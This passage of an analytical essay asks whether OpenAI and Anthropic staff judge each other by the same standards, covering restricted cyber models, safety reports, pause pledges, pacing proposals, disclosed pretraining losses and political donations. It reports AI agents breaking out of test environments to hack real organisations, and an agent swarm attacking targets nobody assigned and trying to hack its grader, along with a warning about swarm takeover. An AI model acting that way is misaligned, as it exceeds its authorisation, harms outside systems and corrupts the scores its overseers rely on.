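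Altman criticised the release two weeks later, on a podcast dated 21 April (Core Memory, *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, 2026). Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him as saying that some people have long wanted "to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group of people". He granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but said that "fear-based marketing is probably the most effective way to justify that". He compared the marketing to announcing "We have built a bomb" and then offering a bomb shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer".

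On 30 April Altman posted that OpenAI would start rolling out GPT-5.5-Cyber "to critical cyber defenders in the next few days", as Dataconomy's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) reported. The limited preview began on 7 May.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Security workers vetted by OpenAI got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller set of partners, responsible for critical infrastructure, got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refused least. In OpenAI's example, which involved a known vulnerability, the standard model would not write code to exploit it. The version for vetted users would write the code but not run it against a live target, and GPT-5.5-Cyber would do both. OpenAI said it restricted access because a more permissive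 model needs stronger checks on who is using it and for what.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| What the lab restricted | The whole model | A more permissive version of GPT-5.5 |
| What everyone else could use | Anthropic's less capable models | GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards |
| First users | About 50 organisations | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure |
| Route to access | Mostly selection by Anthropic, though open-source maintainers could apply | Application and vetting |
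| Main reason given | Safeguards weren't ready, and defenders needed a head start | Permissive behaviour needs closer checks on users |

Mythos and GPT-5.5 had similar hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had both attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, a difference too small to show which is better. GPT-5.5 did better on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

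The schemes differed more in who could use the models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and restricted only the version with fewer safeguards, whereas Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public at all. In a statement quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders* (2026), OpenAI contrasted access for "a very small group of approved partners" with its own "responsible, trusted access for defenders".

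OpenAI held this principle before it faced a charge of hypocrisy. It had started its vetting programme in February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. On 14 April, a week before the podcast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that the programme was growing to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also wrote that it didn't think it right to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and preferred clear criteria such as identity checks.

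But the contrast is weaker at the top level of access, where OpenAI also decided which organisations were responsible enough to use its most permissive model. A hospital's security team without approval from either company could not use Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI still offered the team more than Anthropic did, because the team could use the standard version of GPT-5.5, which refused some security tasks, and apply to be vetted for the version that OpenAI recommended for most security work.

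These differences support Altman's complaint that Anthropic was choosing who could have a powerful model. They give much less support to his suggestion that Anthropic used fear to market it. OpenAI's application process may be fairer than Anthropic's selection of partners, but that isn't evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger or was insincere about it.

OpenAI had itself described the risk of AI-assisted hacking as "already here and accelerating". On 16 April, it wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Under that rule, a lab whose safeguards aren't ready should keep access narrow, which is what Anthropic said it was doing. Altman could have disputed the facts without questioning Anthropic's motives, by arguing that its safeguards were better than it admitted or that it should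 have built them sooner.

Altman's $100 million figure doesn't help his case either, because in Anthropic's announcement it was the value of the free usage offered to participants. But Anthropic planned to charge them afterwards, at $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, so it had a commercial interest in their finding Mythos useful.

People outside OpenAI also suspected marketing. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 April that OpenAI was said to be planning its own limited release, and that some analysts dismissed such releases as a way to create hype. Those analysts applied one standard to both labs, as did Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who told Nolan that the public was relying on the judgment of a few private actors who aren't accountable to it. Iwry was talking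 about Mythos, but his worry applies equally to OpenAI's vetting.

Some evidence suggested that Anthropic had overstated how special Mythos was. According to Nolan, the security firm AISLE found that free, openly available models could detect several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had given those models the specific sections of code that contained the flaws, while Mythos had to find them in whole codebases. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz" but that the caution was justified. He pointed to a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, in which Anthropic's previous best model produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts and Mythos produced 181.

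Altman can't easily say that new facts changed his mind between the podcast and his announcement. OpenAI had already restricted a similar model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users on 14 April, so he was criticising Anthropic's scheme while his own company was running one. This makes an accidental contradiction less likely. From the start, he may have thought the two schemes were different in kind, or he may have been applying a harsher rule to Anthropic.

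Altman's remark about motive looks like a double standard, but the complaint about exclusive access can be defended. He could answer the charge of a double standard by naming something specific Anthropic exaggerated, or by agreeing that OpenAI's restricted releases also work as advertising. But he was talking about a competitor's product shortly before launching his own, so the remark might have been salesmanship he didn't fully believe. It also isn't evidence of what OpenAI's engineers thought of Mythos.

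### What the labs did next

Over the following months, each lab adopted part of the other's approach. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access that security teams could apply for, much like OpenAI's. OpenAI at first limited its next family of models, GPT-5.6, to select partners. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) says it did so because of pressure from the Trump administration to stagger the release, and quotes Altman calling his talks with officials a "collaborative back and forth".

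Government pressure is a reasonable excuse for a narrow release by any lab. In early May, Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos. An OpenAI employee who excuses the limited launch of GPT-5.6 on these grounds should also excuse Anthropic's slowness in widening access to Mythos that spring. The excuse wouldn't cover the original restriction, which Anthropic had announced about three weeks before the Journal's report.

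Anthropic's own statements raise a question about its standards. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations and said that a general release would need "highly robust safeguards" that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. It also warned that other companies could release models like Mythos without safeguards against misuse. By then GPT-5.5, which had come close to Mythos in the Institute's tests, had been publicly available for more than a month.

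A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, its first model of this class for general use, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. An OpenAI employee could fairly ask whether Anthropic had finished the safeguards in seven days or had lowered its standard for them.

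Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards when it wrote the earlier announcement, and a company can be cautious about describing unfinished work. Anthropic also didn't mention GPT-5.5 in its warning about other companies. Showing a double standard here would require evidence that someone at Anthropic called the public release of GPT-5.5 premature and the release of Fable 5 responsible, without pointing to better safeguards on Fable 5.

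### Missing safety documents

In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a system card. Its chatbot had recently called itself "MechaHitler" and posted racist and antisemitic remarks. Safety researchers at two rival labs publicly criticised the company.

Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* reports that Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work at OpenAI, called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He complained that xAI had published nothing about tests for dangerous capabilities and that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition". Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a safety report "reckless", as Fortune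 (2025) also reported.

xAI was not the only lab with a gap in its documents. According to All Global News' *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*, Google took several months to publish a safety report for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not class that model as a frontier one. The two labs do generally publish safety reports for frontier models before releasing them widely.

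GPT-4.1 is a poor comparison for Grok 4 if OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 isn't a frontier model. A modest update to existing technology carries less new danger than a company's most capable model, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which Fortune summarises, listed Grok 4 among the systems that had made major gains in capability. However, OpenAI was classifying its own model. An OpenAI employee who accepts that exemption should also accept it if xAI decides that a comparable model isn't a frontier one.

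Gemini 2.5 Pro is a closer match to Grok 4. In the months before Google published its report, users had a powerful model without a safety report, as Grok 4's users did in July. Google's lapse became less serious once it published, but critics of Grok 4 couldn't yet know whether xAI's report was missing or only late. If critics had kept quiet about Gemini for a month and condemned Grok within days, they would have needed a reason to expect Google's report, and Google's habit of publishing such reports is a fair one.

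Barak and Marks did not simply favour their own employers. Barak credited four of OpenAI's competitors (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek) with customarily publishing safety documents, a practice xAI had ignored. In the posts Al-Sibai quotes, Barak doesn't mention GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released without a system card three months earlier. Admitting this would have made his criticism more convincing.

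All Global News reports that Marks said his own lab, Anthropic, had issues with its release practices, as did OpenAI and Google. He argued that those labs at least "do something, anything to assess safety" before deployment and write down what they find, and that xAI does not. "Issues" is a much milder word than "reckless", and he doesn't seem to have said what Anthropic's issues were. But he used the same mild word for all three labs, and a researcher who was only protecting his employer would have had no reason to group OpenAI and Google with it.

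The line could still reflect group loyalty if safety researchers at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI see one another as colleagues and xAI as an outsider. xAI had also given them a good reason to treat it differently, so their posts alone can't establish whether loyalty played a part.

Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company did no tests for dangerous capabilities. He may have known about tests that outsiders hadn't seen. But his reply doesn't answer the complaint about documents, because xAI could have run every test and still not published the results. Al-Sibai thought outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had done any safety testing, and noted that an anonymous researcher who tried the chatbot found "no meaningful safety guardrails".

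Marks may have gone too far in suggesting that xAI had tested nothing, since he could see only that it had published nothing. When Google's report was late, he accepted that Google had run its tests anyway. Google's record of publishing and Grok's behaviour that month gave him some basis for treating the two companies differently. Still, it would have been safer, and just as damaging, to say "xAI has shown us no tests".

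In an outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic had become more transparent, but that every major lab, including these two, lacked a robust strategy for assessing and controlling risks. Barak and Marks could therefore reasonably believe that their employers published more than xAI did, but they could not conclude from this that their employers were safe. Marks's remark about issues at all three labs suggests that he, at least, did not draw that conclusion.

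### The release of Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which was at least as capable as the best public models of the time. Some people who worried about a race between labs thought this broke an understanding that Anthropic would not release a more capable model than anyone else's. This understanding seems to have come at least partly from informal remarks, such as an employee's reported comment that the company wanted to avoid the very front of the race.

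Breaking such an understanding might be hypocritical, but the obvious test for a double standard is to compare the release of Claude 3 with OpenAI's release of GPT-4 a year earlier. An Anthropic employee who thought GPT-4 had recklessly sped up the race but defended Claude 3 would have to explain how the two releases differed.

She could have pointed to timing. GPT-4 had been public for a year when Claude 3 came out, and Google had already published test results for its top model, Gemini Ultra. Competitors probably learned little from Claude 3 about what was possible. Because this argument depends on the release rather than the company, it would excuse any lab that launched a slightly better model at that point.

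Critics and defenders also disagreed about how a release does harm. Suppose Claude 3 had led OpenAI to bring its next model forward by three months. OpenAI probably wouldn't have cut training time, since it needed a model better than Claude 3, but it might have cut back on product development or on tests for dangerous behaviour. Less testing might not have mattered much for that model, but it could have become a habit that mattered for a more dangerous one. Defenders doubted that OpenAI would hurry, because Claude 3 was only slightly ahead.

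They also argued that commercial success would pay for more safety research at Anthropic, and that the company's presence at the frontier encouraged other labs to adopt better policies. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on a similar argument.

That defence depends on thinking well of Anthropic's safety work. Someone who believed its research was heading in the wrong direction could conclude that the same influence was leading other labs astray and giving everyone a false sense of security. An OpenAI employee could similarly defend GPT-4 by arguing that its revenue paid for OpenAI's safety research. Anthropic employees who found the argument convincing only for Claude 3 would have needed evidence that their own lab's research was better.

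## Cases of scaling, pausing and safety commitments

Outsiders can try a released model, but they learn about a training run mainly from the company doing it, so they have to judge a scaling decision by what the lab promised beforehand and announced afterwards. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each loosened earlier promises, had models break out of tests, and called for slower development. Their staff therefore had several chances to judge a rival by the same rule they applied to themselves.

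### Loosened promises

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework and said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its commitment to pause under certain conditions whether or not its competitors did the same. Zarkesh lists this commitment among the safety policies that Anthropic relaxed "in the name of competitive pressures".

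Both labs left themselves more room to respond to competitors, but the changes differed. OpenAI kept its safeguards and named an event that might lead it to change them, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise straight away. However, Anthropic's promise was more demanding, because stopping development usually sets a lab back more than keeping safeguards on a finished model. An OpenAI employee could fairly say that her company had only prepared for something that might never happen. An Anthropic employee could answer that Anthropic had more to take back because it had promised more.

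For the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" if their models approached a danger limit. Some of the four had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers said this had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

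The institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and several panel members share its concerns, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. That could make the panel too hard on every lab, but it isn't an obvious reason to favour one over another. A more serious limitation is that the finding covers four different policies in one sentence. In its main recommendations, the panel told Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreat from pausing, but told OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. The finding therefore supports treating the changes as similar, but not identical.

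The panel told Anthropic to undo the change, but also gave its safety framework the best grade, a B−. OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The panel's advice and its grade for Anthropic are compatible, because a lab can weaken its policy a lot and still have the strongest one. But loyal employees can choose the comparison that favors their own lab. Anthropic staff can compare the labs' current policies, while OpenAI staff can compare how much each lab has changed its policy. Either comparison is reasonable if a person applies it to every lab, even when it makes their own look bad.

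A promise that depends on rivals' safeguards can also lead a lab to weaken its own because it misjudges theirs. Suppose two labs each promise to keep their safeguards at least as strong as the other's, and both start at 7 out of 10. If each underrates the other by 1 point, each rates the other a 6 and feels free to drop to 6. Each then rates the other a 5 and can drop again. Both could continue like this for years while believing they had kept their promise. OpenAI's condition is narrower, since it applies only if a rival releases a high-risk model, but someone at OpenAI would still have to decide whether the rival's safeguards were comparable.

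The two policy changes don't show how staff at either lab judged the other lab's change. An OpenAI researcher who called Anthropic's new policy a betrayal but her own company's clause realistic would have to name a difference between the two that justified describing them so differently.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's conditional support for a pause is more alike. According to the Future of Life Institute, the two labs endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development within days of each other, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support a pause. But a pause would take effect only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause. To be consistent, staff at these labs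 who think a rival's offer is empty for these reasons must also think their own employer's offer is empty.

### Models that broke out of tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other targets. Anthropic said its models had hacked three organisations. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

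Both labs had the same kind of failure in the same season and responded by pausing some tests, which makes the two cases unusually similar. OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI described this in its policy newsletter as slowing the scaling of some of its most advanced training runs.

OpenAI's larger pause shows that the company was willing to slow valuable work, but a worse failure also calls for a bigger response. People can make OpenAI look good by mentioning only the pause, or bad by mentioning only the break-in. Comparing the two labs fairly would require knowing how much damage each lab's models did, how long staff took to notice, and whether ordinary precautions would have prevented it.

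Group-serving attribution would lead each lab's staff to blame their own incident on a badly configured test and the other lab's on a reckless culture. Either explanation could be true of either lab, but someone who has only read the news about the other lab's incident should be slow to blame that lab's culture.

Amodei used an incident involving OpenAI's agents as a warning. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he named two developments that had changed his mind about the need to slow down. The first was that AI systems were getting better at building their successors, which he said was happening across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to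 hack the grader scoring their work. He also warned that a more capable swarm could seize computers across the internet within a year, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

A competitor's accident is a convenient example of the danger for Amodei, but it could also be the best one. He was worried about large numbers of agents acting together, and OpenAI's incident involved a swarm. He would be applying a double standard if he thought Anthropic's own break-ins were much less alarming but couldn't point to a difference like that. He didn't exempt his company from all criticism. Ball quotes him admitting that in Anthropic's long safety reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

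OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explicitly applied the same standard to every lab, including OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 September he wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* described the statement as odd coming from the head of research at "the company shipping fastest". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios says people hailed as a "generational leap", three days before Pachocki's statement.

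That is a charge of hypocrisy rather than of a double standard, and it isn't conclusive. Pachocki wrote about scaling at maximum speed "for much longer", and OpenAI had already slowed some of its training. A company can also release a finished model while slowing work on the next one. An Anthropic employee who still thinks the timing shows hypocrisy should apply the same test to her own company.

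In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

### Two calls to slow down

Amodei proposed three steps in a September essay and summarised them in its November sequel. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Democratic governments and industry would work together to govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies and has since begun working with such evaluators.

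Altman replied the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him agreeing "with Dario" about the need to pace development, calling the commitment to evaluators "a great idea" and promising that OpenAI would do the same. He added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, so he didn't credit Amodei with persuading him.

This is the opposite of reactive devaluation, in which people think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Altman praised Anthropic's proposed practice by name and said he would copy it. He may have had other motives, since his company would have looked bad after the summer's incidents if it had refused outside evaluators while its main rival accepted them. But a competitor who wanted to belittle the idea could have called it a publicity stunt, as Altman had done with Anthropic's restricted release in April.

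Altman also said that shifting focus to safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Huo reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing.

Neither Altman nor Amodei wanted to stop AI development. On 15 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that Altman had written that pacing is not stopping. Altman also said OpenAI wouldn't wait for Congress before slowing down. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Staff who think this position is sensible in one chief executive and evasive in the other would need a reason, such as evidence that one company had slowed down more.

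### OpenAI's published losses

On 22 November OpenAI disclosed information that labs normally keep secret. Companies first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then teach it to follow instructions, reason and use tools in later stages, together called post-training. The pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts text it hasn't seen.

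If the text contains N pieces, and the model gave the i-th piece a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A perfect predictor would give every correct piece a probability of 1 and have a loss of 0. If a model gives each correct piece a probability of one half, the loss is about 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 2, the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely options. With a probability of one quarter each time, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

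OpenAI published the losses of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of internal code that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If the losses use natural logarithms, as in the formula above, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%.

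In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare labs and inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Altman called the disclosure "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile" and hoped labs could agree on common limits.

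Critics have pointed out several problems with using perplexity as a limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from other methods. Labs also split text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

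A limit on perplexity could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov examined reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' private models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

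### Anthropic's delay

Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety work, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026).

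*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic continued its research during the delay, so it could keep finding better methods.

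A less conspicuous commitment might do more. Anthropic has agreed, only as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Lifland's group estimates that if this wait stayed in force while AI progress accelerated, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

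Amodei stressed that no safety or security incident had caused the delay, whereas OpenAI's slowdown in the summer followed an accident. But Anthropic had had its own breakout a few months earlier, which weakens the contrast between a voluntary slowdown and a forced one.

Outsiders can't easily check how much a lab gave up by delaying. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be egregious, and that someone would blow the whistle. A third cited the transfer of researchers as evidence that the company was making real sacrifices. The same doubts apply to OpenAI's summer slowdown, because outsiders don't know which runs it would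 otherwise have scaled up.

Amodei had defended Anthropic's record in October by pointing to other sacrifices. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), he said the company had held Mythos back for four months and turned away firms controlled from China. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice in ways that aren't obvious. A fair critic would also ask how much choice OpenAI had.

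### Credit for the other side

OpenAI published its own proposal within hours of Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman called on AI companies to agree on safety standards for superintelligence and to limit how far it surpasses human intelligence. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes their essay as both a response to Amodei's earlier proposals and a plan of their own.

The two companies gave each other some credit in November, though less warmly than Altman had in September. Pachocki wrote of the need for "shared" safety measures and linked the word "shared" to Amodei's first essay. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei noted that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer, according to InfoQ. These are modest acknowledgements, but each man was writing mainly to promote his own company's plan, so the space he gave a rival is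 a poor measure of what he thought of it.

Others were more willing to compare the companies. Mowshowitz reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked OpenAI for sharing its losses and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Mowshowitz also thanked OpenAI for making a real sacrifice, and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their losses too. Some social media users quoted by InfoQ dismissed both OpenAI and Anthropic. One accused Anthropic of seeking a protected position and OpenAI of wanting a freeze before its money ran out.

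The concessions themselves are too different to count as matched acts:

| Step | What it costs the lab | Direct effect on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Outsiders can see its internal practices | None |
| OpenAI publishes its losses | Competitors learn more about its progress | None, but labs could base a limit on them |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | Time in a close race | Dangerous capabilities arrive about 2 to 3 days later |
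| Anthropic waits 14 days before using new models for capabilities research | Two weeks without its best tool for that research | Full automation of AI research arrives about two weeks later, if the wait stays in force |

Staff could disagree about these steps without bias, because some care more about what a lab gave up and others about what it achieved. OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's delay both look generous when judged by what the lab gave up, but neither has much direct effect on the pace of AI. An employee applies a double standard if she praises her own lab's step for what the lab gave up and dismisses the rival's for how little it achieved. An Anthropic employee might say that six weeks is a long time in a race and that publishing a graph slows nobody down. An OpenAI employee might say that her company gave away a closely guarded secret and that Anthropic's delay slows AI by only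 three days.

### Whose measure

To agree on a limit, labs need to agree on what to measure, and any choice will hurt some of them more than others. Zarkesh, who calls OpenAI's disclosure an olive branch, thinks OpenAI may also believe that a limit based on perplexity would favour it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do.

A limit on perplexity would restrict improvements in pretraining but leave labs free to improve their models in other ways. It would suit a lab that is relatively good at post-training. OpenAI made most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 through post-training, so it has some reason to expect it could cope. But its pretraining has improved rapidly since early 2026, and a strict limit would remove that advantage. Outsiders can't tell how Anthropic would fare without knowing its pretraining losses.

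Capability tests would cover progress from every stage of training, which makes them a more direct guide to danger. But a lab could exploit a limit on scores for particular tests, because a lab whose models did relatively badly on those tests would have more room to keep scaling. Good tests are also hard to write, and Zarkesh thinks the ways models fail are becoming harder to measure.

Either company could therefore make a respectable case for the measure that suits it, and its staff could sincerely believe it. Imagining the labs' positions reversed is a useful check here too. An OpenAI researcher who favours a perplexity limit on safety grounds should still favour it if it would block OpenAI's next model but not Anthropic's. An Anthropic researcher who favours capability tests should still want them if Claude would be the first model to reach the limit.

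## Cases of policy lobbying

A lab that wants its rivals to accept a limit on AI usually needs a law. Labs lobby by writing public letters for or against bills, suggesting amendments, circulating draft laws among members of Congress and giving money to groups that campaign on AI. In the United States, many disputes over AI legislation concern preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Several states have passed AI safety laws and Congress hasn't, so a preemption clause can matter more than any other part of a federal bill.

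Two labs can use the same lobbying method for opposite ends, one spending money to support stricter rules and the other to support looser ones. Some people judge a method by the cause it serves, as Reimer and colleagues found with protests. An Anthropic employee who approves of her company's political donations because they support regulation isn't necessarily favouring her own lab. She would be favouring it if she disapproved of OpenAI giving the same amount to the same group.

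### Election money

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 as a $100 million network to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back, according to Fortune (2025). It is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans each gave it $12.5 million in 2025, according to election records cited by Gizmodo.

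The group had said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. The couple didn't, and in June Brockman told OpenAI staff he had no plans to (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. It gave another $20 million in July. Its CEO, Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

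| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Whose money | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million (2025) | Their own | Lighter regulation |
| Anthropic | Public First Action | $40 million (February and July 2026) | The company's | More safeguards |
| Dario Amodei | A super PAC | $1 million (reported July 2026) | His own | More safeguards |

Amodei's personal donation is the closest match to the Brockmans', although they gave 25 times as much. Anyone who thinks AI executives shouldn't fund super PACs should object to both donations. Someone who worries about how much influence a donor can buy has reason to object more to the larger one.

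Anthropic's company donations are harder to compare. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement had not mentioned this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the group as backing congressional candidates. Both accounts could be accurate, because the group has other donors and several political committees. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter.

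The restriction matters less if the group would have paid for public education anyway, because Anthropic's money then frees other donations for elections. Amodei seems to have seen the money partly as a way to counter Leading the Future. In a December post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) reproduced in translation, he listed funding opposition to that group among Anthropic's political efforts.

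The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and who lost his primary.

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center adds up more than $180 million in political giving by AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic. It makes the same objection to both sides' giving, that a few rich donors are buying influence over how the government regulates them. For someone who shares that objection, the donations are comparable whatever their aims.

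### What staff said about the spending

Each side described its own spending as responsible. In December 2025 Brockman posted that the government must work with the people building AI "to ensure AI is developed responsibly at home" (Business Insider, 2026). Anthropic wrote in February that AI companies have a responsibility to help the technology serve the public good, and that "vast resources" had gone to organisations that opposed such efforts.

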